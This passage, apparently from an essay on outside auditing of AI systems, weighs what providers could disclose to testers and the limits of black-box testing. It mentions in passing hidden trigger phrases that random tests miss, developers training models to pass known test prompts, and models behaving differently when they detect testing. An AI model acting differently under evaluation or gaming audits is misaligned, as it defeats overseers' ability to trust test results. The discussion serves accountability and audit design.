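Users could run much better tests if providers offered a complete list of the inputs behind an answer, an easy way to repeat runs, log-probabilities and fixed model versions, though there is a reasonable objection to each.

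A list of inputs taken from a log of the context would cover more than ChatGPT's memory sources, which may be incomplete. It would include the system prompt, retrieved pages and tool results. These may contain other people's personal data, such as an email from a colleague, and companies may regard their prompts as trade secrets. A provider could address much of the privacy concern by naming an item without showing its contents and letting the user exclude it for a test.

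Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. In the phone contract case, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling applies only to decisions covered by Article 15(1)(h), but this procedure is a sensible model for hidden prompts more generally.

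Cost is a serious objection to repeat runs. Running each of two versions 20 times requires 40 answers. If users requested such a test for one answer in a hundred, the provider would have to generate 40% more answers. At one in a thousand, it would have to generate 4% more. Providers could reasonably limit free tests in a general chatbot. An employer deciding whether to interview someone has a much weaker case for limiting them, because few applicants will ask and the decision matters far more to an applicant than the cost of 100 runs matters to the company.

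Employers may also worry about people who file requests only to cause trouble, but they can already refuse some of these requests. In March 2026, as Agence Europe reports, the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation may refuse a request for personal data as abusive if the person's sole purpose is to seek compensation for an alleged breach.

Log-probabilities would reduce the number of runs users need, but they also give outsiders partial information about a model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues class them as "grey-box" access and point out that attackers can use them to find inputs that make a model misbehave. Competitors might also use them to train a copy. A provider could reduce both risks by returning only the probabilities of a few short answers that the user names, such as "yes" and "no", rounded to the nearest percentage point. That would be enough to notice a fall from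 90% to 60%. It would help less with models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final word depends on the preceding reasoning, which varies between runs, so users would still need several runs.

Fixed versions matter because a model's answers can change with updates, and Liao and Wortman Vaughan note that providers often don't disclose the details. An applicant who questions a rejection three months later needs a test of the version used in her case. Keeping old versions costs money, and some have known faults, but a provider could use them only to rerun contested decisions and delete each one when the period for complaints ends.

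Fixed versions and published tests also make gaming easier. A developer that knows which names the testers use can train the model to treat those names equally without fixing the underlying problem. Testers can respond by keeping some prompts secret and writing new ones for each round. Applicants can also game a system by hiding a career gap once they know it counts against them. Employers therefore have reason to verify important facts, and perhaps to reconsider whether the gap should count at all.

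### What outsiders can't find out

Even with all four of these, Casper and colleagues would not consider outside testing enough for a rigorous audit. Their most convincing reason is that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a system fails at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ random cases is $(1-p)^n$. After 300 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to inputs like the ones tested. Random tests would almost never include a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave, so passing them doesn't rule one out.

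Outsiders also can't test the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may give even-handed advice because the model is fair or because a filter blocks its worst answers. The two would look the same until someone found a bad answer that the filter missed.

Casper and colleagues add that what-if explanations often mislead because black-box methods fail to identify which features cause an output. This is too broad as a criticism of direct tests. If a tester randomly varies the name on a CV and compares enough runs, the change of name did cause the difference in outputs. The tester goes wrong by attributing that difference to gender when the new name also suggests a different age.

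Their own example of what internal access offers is less persuasive. An auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. Outside tests can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could check whether they reveal the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be adapting its answers to the user's politics. That would be strong evidence, but a capable model will almost always represent something a user has just told it. Finding the information there doesn't show that the model uses it, so the auditor would have to run another input-and-output test inside the model, altering the activations to see whether the answers change.

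Documents may be more useful than activations in many cases. Casper and colleagues call access to a developer's documents, data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. In the hiring example, an auditor could find the instruction "mark down gaps longer than a year" within a minute by reading the employer's prompt, while thousands of tests would give only indirect evidence of it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum that any audit needs, because it provides evidence about how the particular system behaves. This is compatible with the view that black-box access alone is not enough. But the paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. An auditor who uses an API may be testing a different system prompt from the one in the product, and a model may behave differently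 if it detects that it is being tested.

Companies object that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run tests through a restricted interface or work at the company's offices, under confidentiality rules like those financial auditors follow. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. These precedents show that controlled access is possible, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem.

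Liao and Wortman Vaughan raise a different concern, which applies even to perfect tests. Companies can use transparency to shift responsibility to users, who then have to find the faults themselves and may have no way to get them fixed. A rejected applicant shouldn't need to know what a permutation test is. A two-sentence what-if answer and a person who can reverse the decision would help her more than a dashboard of influence scores. Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, it also gives people the right to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

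Regulators can investigate further than users can. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises many general-purpose AI products. Under the 2026 amendments, it can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documents through the national regulators. If the 400 volunteers found that a chatbot's legal advice varied with the name, they could send the AI Office their prompts and every result. Its auditors could then look for the cause in the system prompt, the filters and the model, which the volunteers couldn't see.
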